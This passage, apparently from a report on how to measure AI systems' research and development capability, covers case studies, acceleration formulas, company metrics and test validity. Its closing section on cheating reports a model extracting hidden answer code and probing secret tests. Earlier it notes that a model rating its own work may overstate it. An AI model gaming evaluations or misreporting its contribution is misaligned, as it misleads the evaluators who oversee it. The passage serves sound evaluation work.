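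A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that he also said his group had studied the system for years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had shared its research with Claude.

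Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he could not show that it did. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says information about his group's work may have reached the model through its training data, but he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests. According to NDTV, Anthropic has said that it did not train the model on users' conversations.

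An assessor should begin by dividing the discovery into parts, because "Claude discovered it" could refer to any of them.

| Part of the work | Who did it, by Anthropic's account | What an assessor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a family of enzymes to search | Anthropic's scientists | Why they chose it, and what they already knew |
| Searching the DNA data | About 950 agents, in 21 hours | The full instructions, tools and background notes |
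| Noticing the repeated pattern | One agent | The log, and any earlier description the agent could have seen |
| Deciding to follow it up | The agent reported it and the scientists pursued it | What became of the other leading candidates |
| Testing it in the laboratory | Anthropic's scientists | Who planned the experiments |
| Explaining what the system does | Nobody so far | Later publications |

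The enzyme appeared in earlier research, and Anthropic claims only that Claude recognised the pattern beside the enzyme's gene and what it might mean. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) gives some evidence for this by citing transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. Transcripts can show that nobody pointed to the pattern during the search, but they can't rule out that the model had already learned about it in training.

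The instructions also matter. Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of one kind of enzyme, which left much to Claude's judgement. But someone had to know that this kind of enzyme was promising to search for. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a blog post quoted by Scripps News that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

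Two further tests could help settle the matter. In the first, an independent examiner with access to Anthropic's systems would search the training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts. In the second, several biologists who had not heard of the finding would each write instructions for the search, and the agents would rerun it with each set. The direction from Anthropic's scientists probably contributed little if the agents found the pattern with nearly all of the instructions, and a lot if they found it only with the original ones. The second test should use a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything, provided that it is capable enough. An older model might fail simply because it is weaker.

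Mestre's dated drafts could establish that his group found the system first, and he would then deserve the scientific credit. An independent rediscovery would still be impressive as a demonstration of AI capability, because Claude would have noticed in 21 hours something that specialists also considered worth years of study. But noticing it would be a small part of a research project. Scripps News quotes Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, as saying that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

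### Software, where there is nothing to manufacture

Software can go from an idea to a finished product without any of these delays. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used about 50 automated workflows of Claude agents to translate Bun, a widely used set of tools for JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days, and estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

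For each file, one agent wrote the new code and at least two others looked for errors in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, so they had less reason to accept its assumptions. At its fastest, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner chose the new language and decided to translate everything at once. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to convert the code, tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448, then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to interfere with one another's work, and he had their instructions changed. Because he chose many of the next steps, the project would not meet a definition of broad research capability that leaves those choices to the AI system. It is still strong evidence of uplift, although nobody measured how long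 a human team would have taken.

Bun's existing tests also gave the agents an unusually good way to check their work. The tests made about a million checks and worked whatever language the program was written in, so the agents could find out within minutes whether the new version behaved like the old one. Battery chemists have no comparable way to check their work. The agents were also copying a program that already worked, so the project is evidence about reproducing technology more than about inventing it.

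Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using the new version of Bun on 17 June, about six weeks after the work began. The programmer Simon Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any publicly available (Willison, 2026).

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested whether newcomers could design a nuclear weapon from public information. It asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons work to produce a credible design. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might follow the first few nuclear powers. The physicists succeeded after about three years, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the experiment.

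The experiment's rules are more useful to an assessor than its subject. The physicists could use only open literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified support. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's "raised eyebrows" might have revealed that they were on the right track. They recorded what they had known about the subject beforehand and any secrets that seemed to have leaked out. An assessor could use the same rules to keep the experts who supervise an AI system from accidentally giving it ideas.

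The experiment also shows that results depend heavily on who takes part. The participants had no experience with weapons, but they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the veteran designer who edited their report doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. The participants chose a harder approach than necessary, partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers pointed out that a government might have cared more about quick results. Designers of a modern test should therefore tell participants whether speed, cost or performance matters most.

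The experiment had no comparison group and tested only the design of the device, which nobody built. The National Security Archive considers access to the necessary materials the most significant barrier to building one. An assessor could safely repeat the method with a product that a company has built but never described publicly, such as a heart pump. Recent engineering graduates would try to design it with and without AI, and the company's engineers would judge the designs against their own test data.

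### Scoring a development project

All of these cases involve some useful result, but they got very different distances towards a working technology. On NASA's scale of technology readiness, the enzyme finding is at level 1, because researchers have observed something and don't yet know what it does. The protein recipe worked in a laboratory, which puts it at about level 4. The Rust version of Bun is at level 8 or 9, since people already use it. A single score for "development ability" would hide these differences, and it would also hide how much people contributed. An assessor can keep them apart with the following procedure:

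1. Before the project starts, write down what the product must do, its current readiness level, the deadline, the budget and the evidence needed for each higher level.
2. During the project, log every hour of human work and whether the person supplied labour, permission or an idea.
3. At the end, have judges who took no part in the work find the highest level at which the product passes every test.
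4. Give the written instructions to at least two outside laboratories and ask them to make the product again.
5. Add up the cost of all attempts, including the failures.
6. Give the same task, budget and deadline to a human team without the AI system.

The outside laboratories should receive only what the system wrote down, and the assessor should log any questions they ask. If a laboratory can make the product only after a long call with the original technicians, the instructions are incomplete. Reproduction is easier for software because another group can install the program and run tests that the developers have not seen.

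The total cost should include materials, computing, wages and a fair share of the laboratory equipment. Human hours and elapsed time should be recorded separately. The Next Web gives an example from chemical analysis, in which Claude took less than 25 minutes to produce a report from an instrument's data. A chemist would need 30 minutes to an hour for the same sample, but the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude therefore saved at most about an hour of a chemist's work and nearly four days of elapsed time. Much of the four days was presumably waiting, which a better-organised laboratory might have avoided without Claude.

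The table shows invented results for a battery electrolyte, with the same six-month deadline for everyone. The third column adds experts who use the AI system, so that the assessor can measure uplift as well as what the system can do on its own.

| Measure | Experts alone | Experts with AI | AI with technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness level, start to finish | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Outside laboratories that reproduced the result | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
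| Total cost | $700,000 | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| Expert hours | 3,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Technician hours | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| Important ideas from people | All | Most | One |

Here the experts got one level further with AI than without it and spent slightly less. The AI system with technicians matched the experts working alone, using a thirtieth of the expert hours. That would be a striking result even though a person supplied one important idea. The assessor would want to know what that idea was and whether the project would have failed without it.

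With only one project in each column, the result could easily be luck, so the assessor should repeat the comparison with several products. The assessor should also investigate why the reproduction failed. The electrolyte may not work reliably, or the technicians may have done something out of habit, such as drying the glassware twice, that the AI system didn't know about and so didn't write down.

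## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Comparing a few projects can show how much an AI system helps a team with one product, but not whether a whole company or field is moving faster. AI developers have begun to publish figures on whether their own research is moving faster, but these are easy to misread because they measure different things.

Some measures of AI's effect on research cover inputs, such as hours, money and computing power. Others cover productivity, meaning how much each researcher gets done. A third kind covers the rate of progress, meaning how fast results improve, such as how quickly models become more capable or batteries hold more charge. A battery laboratory could double its spending on AI, run twice as many experiments per chemist and still improve its batteries at the old rate if it learned little from the extra experiments.

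In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work, including agents that run side by side. The figure measures input, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed test adds a full workday to the total. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked.

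### What a doubled rate of progress means

Anthropic gives an example in version 3.1 of its policy. Suppose a developer normally triples the computing power it uses to train models each year, and better algorithms make each unit of that power three times as effective. The combined gain is ninefold a year. At double the rate of progress, the developer makes two normal years of progress in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

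For any normal yearly gain G and any acceleration a, the formula is:

> new yearly gain = G^a

A small error in the acceleration *a* therefore makes a large difference to the gain. In Anthropic's ninefold example, raising the acceleration from 1.5 to 3 raises the gain from 27-fold to 729-fold.

The formula also works for results that fall over time. If the cost of a battery normally drops by 10 per cent a year, 90 per cent of it remains after one year and 81 per cent after two. At double the rate of progress, the cost drops by 19 per cent in one year.

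Automated research may improve algorithms long before it helps anyone build chip factories. If computing power in Anthropic's example still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold to reach the total of 81. That is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year, so research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

Making researchers twice as productive may not double the rate of progress either, because they may try their best ideas first or get in each other's way. Economists often represent this by raising research effort to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effort.

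### How waiting limits the speed-up

Suppose a battery project takes 100 days. The team works for 60 of them and spends the other 40 waiting for cells to charge and discharge. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the work takes 6 days but the waiting still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times as fast. If the team had instead worked for 90 days and waited for 10, the same speedup in the work would cut the project to 19 days, making it about 5.3 times as fast.

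If f is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

> overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, because Gene Amdahl made the same argument about parallel computers in 1967. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − f). This limit is 2.5 for the project with 40 days of waiting and 10 for the one with 10 days.

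Further improvements in AI also save less and less time. When AI makes the work ten times as fast, the first project takes 46 days, and 87 per cent of that time is waiting. Making the work a hundred times as fast would save only about five more days.

The shares in this table are invented, but they show how much fields could differ.

| Field | Share of time AI can speed up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
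|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with computer-checked proofs | 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| AI research | 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| Battery chemistry | 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Drug development with clinical trials | 15% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

AI can't double a project's speed unless it speeds up work that took more than half of the project's original time. On these figures, an AI system could do all the thinking in battery chemistry without doubling the speed of any project. An assessor who required a doubling before calling a system dangerous would never apply that label to this one, even if it could replace every battery expert.

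The formula assumes that waiting time is fixed, but a good model might predict after a week of testing which cells will fail after five months. It also describes how long one project takes, rather than how many a laboratory finishes. With enough test equipment, a company could run ten projects at once and finish ten times as many a year, even if each still took months. An assessor should record both the time per project and the number of projects finished per year.

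AI can also create new work, because people have to check its output. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing much more code, the company's progress depended on how fast people could review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. If checking the AI's work added 10 days to the 46-day battery project, the speed-up would fall from 2.2 to 1.8.

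### When AI research speeds itself up

In AI research, a better model can help to build the next one. Whether this feedback accelerates progress depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a developer needs 12 months for a new generation of models, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. If each generation also requires 1.3 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 10.4 months and the one after that takes about 9. If each generation requires 1.7 times as much research, the next one takes 13.6 months, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research more with each generation.

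The gain from each generation also shrinks as fixed delays take up more of the schedule. Most other fields have a weaker feedback loop. A better battery, for example, does little to help anyone invent the next one.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI published a second set of figures in November 2026, which sensibly separated inputs, the research process and outputs. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers gave the agents these tasks in the course of their work, so the tasks are more realistic than most benchmarks.

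Success varied greatly with the kind of task. The table's figures come from OpenAI, except the two for technical questions and for training and test environments, which come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
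| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and test environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports agents' success rates in broader categories: 69 per cent for communication tasks, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for work on research infrastructure. Under the bottleneck formula, the weak areas could matter more than the strong ones. For example, if a project can't start until someone has built a reliable test environment, automatic monitoring of the later training run saves little time.

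Part of the rise could also come from people learning what to delegate. OpenAI acknowledges this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of clear tasks and 10 per cent of vague ones. If a quarter of its tasks are clear, it succeeds 22.5 per cent of the time. If its users learn to choose clearer tasks, so that three quarters are clear, it succeeds 47.5 per cent of the time without having improved. An assessor can rule this out by giving new models a sample of the old tasks.

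The scoring needs checking too. In September OpenAI said it used an AI agent to classify outcomes and left out uncertain ones. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The results look much weaker at a higher standard of reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' data to estimate that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for vague instructions and broken tools. Estimates that combine capability scores with METR's time horizons give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam attributes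 the gap to the messiness of real work. Part of it could also come from differences between the people in the comparison, because an expert who knows a company's code may finish in minutes a task that takes an outside programmer hours.

OpenAI also asked researchers how much they valued the agents. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power. If the staffing answer is right and output depends on headcount, 60 people with agents do at least as much as 100 without, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, so the researchers' answers had no consequences.

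In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. The poll is relevant evidence because this comparison is close to OpenAI's 2025 threshold for a High level of self-improvement. However, the poll did not measure output, and a researcher might prefer the model because it is available at any hour.

Inputs have risen far more than the rate of progress. Agent running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase since May, according to Infobae. OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's figure for the whole frontier is 14 points a year since late 2024. If the scales match, OpenAI's progress was about 17 per cent faster than the frontier's.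 Some of the new agent work may lead to progress later, but an assessor who reported the elevenfold rise as a research speed-up would greatly overstate the effect.

OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where the ideas behind its models came from, and an assessor could do the same. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one pretraining researcher credited the coding agent Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

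### Anthropic's measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4 Claude "leads" the work, doing most of a task under supervision. The share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, which includes close collaboration with people, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

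The index measures automation rather than speed. If AI made the 26 per cent instantaneous and left everything else unchanged, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger effect must come partly from AI's help with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI assistance drives most progress, rather than fully autonomous contributions.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two weaknesses that Anthropic admits in its index. Developers have no standard method for calculating such an index, and an AI system that rates AI work may overstate its own contribution. The same work could score 26 per cent at one company and 15 per cent at another if they drew task boundaries differently.

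METR measured progress itself using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that the true acceleration on well-defined tasks was a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

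Anthropic's own published estimates were lower than METR's. The system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An earlier card, for Opus 5.5, gave at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Neither figure amounts to a sustained doubling, and METR's range extends well below two.

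METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. An acceleration of 1.9 means that the rate of progress rose by 0.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, progress without AI would have reached about 1.18 times the old rate. AI then made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, rather than 1.9 times. Anthropic's threshold uses the rate without AI as one of its baselines, so whether the company has met it could depend on this difference.

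The calculation could also underestimate AI's effect. AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so the old rate was partly due to AI, and the true effect could be larger than 1.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic's acceleration threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

METR also says that 2023 to 2025 may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, which would make the past year look better than it was. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute does not settle this, since spending also pays for staff, data and experiments.

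A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose model scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one new training method adds another 10. Progress doubles that year and then returns to normal. Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with one large jump at Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models suggest a steeper trend. An assessor therefore needs scores from internal models, preferably from several generations after the supposed change.

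Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Even a real twelvefold gain could be consistent with a 1.9-fold acceleration across the company, if it applied to only about half of the time it takes to develop new models.

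METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. It also criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the chance of a large acceleration before full automation.

Nearly all these figures come from the companies, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Toner and colleagues had complained in January 2026 that the public depended on patchy, voluntary releases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reasonably argues that public benchmarks can't supply the missing information, because they don't measure what happens inside a developer. This limitation makes access for outside assessors more important, especially when a company is about to sell shares.

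### Evidence from software

Claims that AI speeds up research are easiest to check in software, because programmers leave detailed records and outsiders can study their finished products. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although they believed it had made them faster.

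METR (2026) later estimated that AI made developers who returned for a second study 18 per cent faster and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Developers who rely heavily on AI have good reason to refuse a study that forbids it half the time, so as AI becomes more useful, such trials will tend to lose the developers whom AI helps most.

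Records of real projects avoid that problem, but measuring activity can be misleading. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. Programmers may have used the extra code to fix small problems or build things that few people wanted. An assessor who counted only code would therefore report a large increase even though public use had not clearly changed.

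Some early gains also fade. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but their code stayed more complex and produced more warnings from automated checks, which then slowed them down. A one-month study would have missed these later effects.

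Anthropic's merged code raises the same difficulty. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

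The result depends heavily on that assumption. In one common economic model, if coding makes up half of research, eight times as much useful code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, there is only four times as much useful code, and output only doubles. If the code is also harder to maintain, the gain could be smaller still. An assessor could check the assumption by having programmers compare random samples of old and new code without knowing when each was written.

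### Research outside AI

Other fields have published nothing comparable to the developers' internal figures, so most of the evidence for those fields comes from publication records. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Their work covered a nearly 5 per cent narrower range of topics and prompted less engagement among later researchers.

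Ambitious scientists with large groups may be more likely to adopt new tools, so the comparison doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. The study also covers several decades of machine learning, and most of its papers predate today's agents. The narrower focus still matters, because if AI draws chemists towards problems with plenty of data, the number of papers could rise while progress on neglected problems slows.

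In late 2024 a paper on materials science seemed to provide much stronger evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, claimed in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and new product prototypes rose by 17 per cent.

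In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the study's data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The study had appeared excellent because it reported random assignment and a large sample, and followed ideas from the laboratory to products. Prominent economists had praised it, and newspapers had reported it widely. An assessor should give its figures no weight, including where later reports repeat them.

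Readers could check the paper's statistics but not whether the experiment had taken place. Before relying on a study of a private laboratory, an assessor should confirm with the company that the experiment happened, inspect the original records and have another team repeat the analysis. Publication records are a cruder measure, but anyone can recount them.

### Running a measurement in a laboratory

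A proper measurement would compare the same researchers with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. Introducing AI in stages may be more practical than taking it away. For example, a battery company with 20 teams could give a new system to 10 of them, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. The keenest users would have less reason to drop out because every team would eventually get the system.

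The company should record how long each project takes, how much of that time is waiting, and how many projects fail. It should also have outside chemists judge the results without knowing which teams had the system. If teams with AI finish 50 per cent more projects but other laboratories can reproduce only half as many of their results, those teams have produced fewer reproducible results than the teams without it.

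Teams share a building, so those without AI may pick up ideas or code from those with it, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Teams may also compete for furnaces. If the teams with AI book all the furnace time, they will look faster partly because they have slowed the others down. Fixed equipment quotas would help, but they would also hide a bottleneck that would matter in normal use.

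A trial like this measures productivity. To measure progress, the company needs several years of records, from before it used AI, for a result that matters, such as the charge its cells hold after 1,000 cycles. It could use them to estimate how much that result would have improved without AI, then compare that with the actual improvement. New factories, higher budgets and rivals' discoveries can also affect the result, so this estimate of AI's effect will always be less certain than the trial's.

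## Keeping the measurements valid

The speed of a company's research is hard to measure because so much else changes at the same time. Testing a single model is simpler, but its score can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to its research ability. These errors can make the model look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Whether the test measures research

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half came with any evidence that they measured what their developers claimed.

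Tests of research ability tend to make models look too strong because the easiest tasks to write are those a computer can mark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that a program can score every task behind METR's time horizons, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. These tasks leave out situations such as a battery chemist ruining the last sample of a rare salt.

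METR acknowledges these differences and has begun to add messier tasks. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One new task required models to design evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

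A test can also make a model look weaker than it is by requiring an unrelated skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format. A model that works out the right reaction but puts it in the wrong kind of file may score zero on a chemistry test. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model try again.

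Comparing scores across tests can show whether either problem is serious. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions from measurement theory. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If an assessor tests 12 models in robotics, immunology and batteries, and all three sets of scores rise and fall almost exactly with the models' scores in ordinary programming, the three tests may all be measuring programming ability. Adding tasks that need little code would help to check this.

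### Under-elicitation

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic described the lapse more mildly in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), as a missed chance of "slightly better" performance, and said its models were still well short of the thresholds.

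That was a reasonable defence in 2024, because a model far below a threshold can score several points higher with better testing and still be below it. It is much less reassuring now that Anthropic has told a regulator it has met its AI research threshold. The company also began tracking such gaps, and lengthened the interval between testing rounds from three months to six so its staff would not have to rush.

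The choice of tools can matter as much as the instructions. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of AI's practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR did not test models with either. An assessor should run each model twice, once with a standard set of tools so that models can be compared, and once with the developer's best software to get closer to what users can achieve.

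The assessor can check whether the budget was large enough by raising it and watching the score. If a model solves 20 per cent of tasks with $100 per task, 35 per cent with $1,000 and 50 per cent with $10,000, its score is still rising and its limit is unknown. If it solves 35 per cent with $1,000 and 36 per cent with $10,000, more money is unlikely to help.

More money doesn't always make agents competitive with people, however. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve equal improvements. It tested six models with budgets of up to $10,000 a run on speeding up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so at larger budgets human experts would have achieved more for the same money.

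Repeated attempts raise scores too. If a model solves a task 30 per cent of the time, five independent attempts give it an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. The report should give both figures, since the higher one matters only where failures are easy to reject.

Safeguards can also hide ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers who report only results from a model with its safeguards on understate how dangerous the model would be if someone later bypassed them. The assessor should therefore test a version that does not refuse, and record separately how the public version performs.

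Under-elicitation often shows up in the failed runs. If the agent ran out of money, refused the task or could not open a file, the failure is weak evidence about its research ability. But even a careful assessor can't prove that nobody else would get better results from the agent, so research tests show its minimum capabilities, not its upper limit. Britain's AI Security Institute said the same of its own cybersecurity tests of OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

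### Contamination

Contamination makes a model look stronger than it is, because the model reproduces an answer from its training data or looks it up instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on similar new questions written by other researchers.

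A developer can also gain an unfair advantage without training on the test questions. *How to game the METR plot* argues that because the topics of METR's tasks are public, a developer can raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Bean and colleagues describe a slower version, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark until their methods suit that benchmark particularly well.

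Assessors usually protect a test by keeping its questions private. Testing a model on the developer's computers reveals the questions to the developer, so the assessor needs a written promise that the developer will not keep them or train on them. Holding back some questions for later models also helps. An assessor who has to publish questions can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data.

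Another protection is to use only material that appeared after the model's training data ended. The date of a journal article is not enough, since its authors may have posted a draft or given a talk a year earlier. Newer questions may also simply be harder. To separate the two effects, the assessor can add an older model whose training ended before any of the material appeared:

| Model | Score on older questions | Score on newer questions | Difference |
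|---|---|---|---|
| New model, which may have seen the older questions | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Old model, which can't have seen either set | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

In this invented example, the newer questions seem to be about 8 points harder, and contamination could explain the other 12. The estimate is rough, because harder questions may not lower both models' scores by the same amount. A large gap would still be a good reason to ignore the score on the older questions.

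A date cut-off is useless if the agent can search the web during the test. Blocking all internet access fixes this, but scientists look things up, and an agent that can't may look weaker. A good compromise is an offline library of papers from before a fixed date, like the one Adamczewski and Bloom used for the Erdős problems. If the task needs live websites, the assessor should allow only approved ones, log every request and search the logs for the source of the question.

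### Cheating

METR counts it as cheating when an agent tries to improve its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

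The model's 50 per cent time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. To see one reason why, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the assessor discards the four cheating runs and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

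Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

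All three values also depend on METR having caught the cheating. Any cheating it missed counted as honest success and raised the estimate. METR adds that a task's instructions and exact wording can change how often a model cheats, so a different assessor might have found a different rate with the same model.

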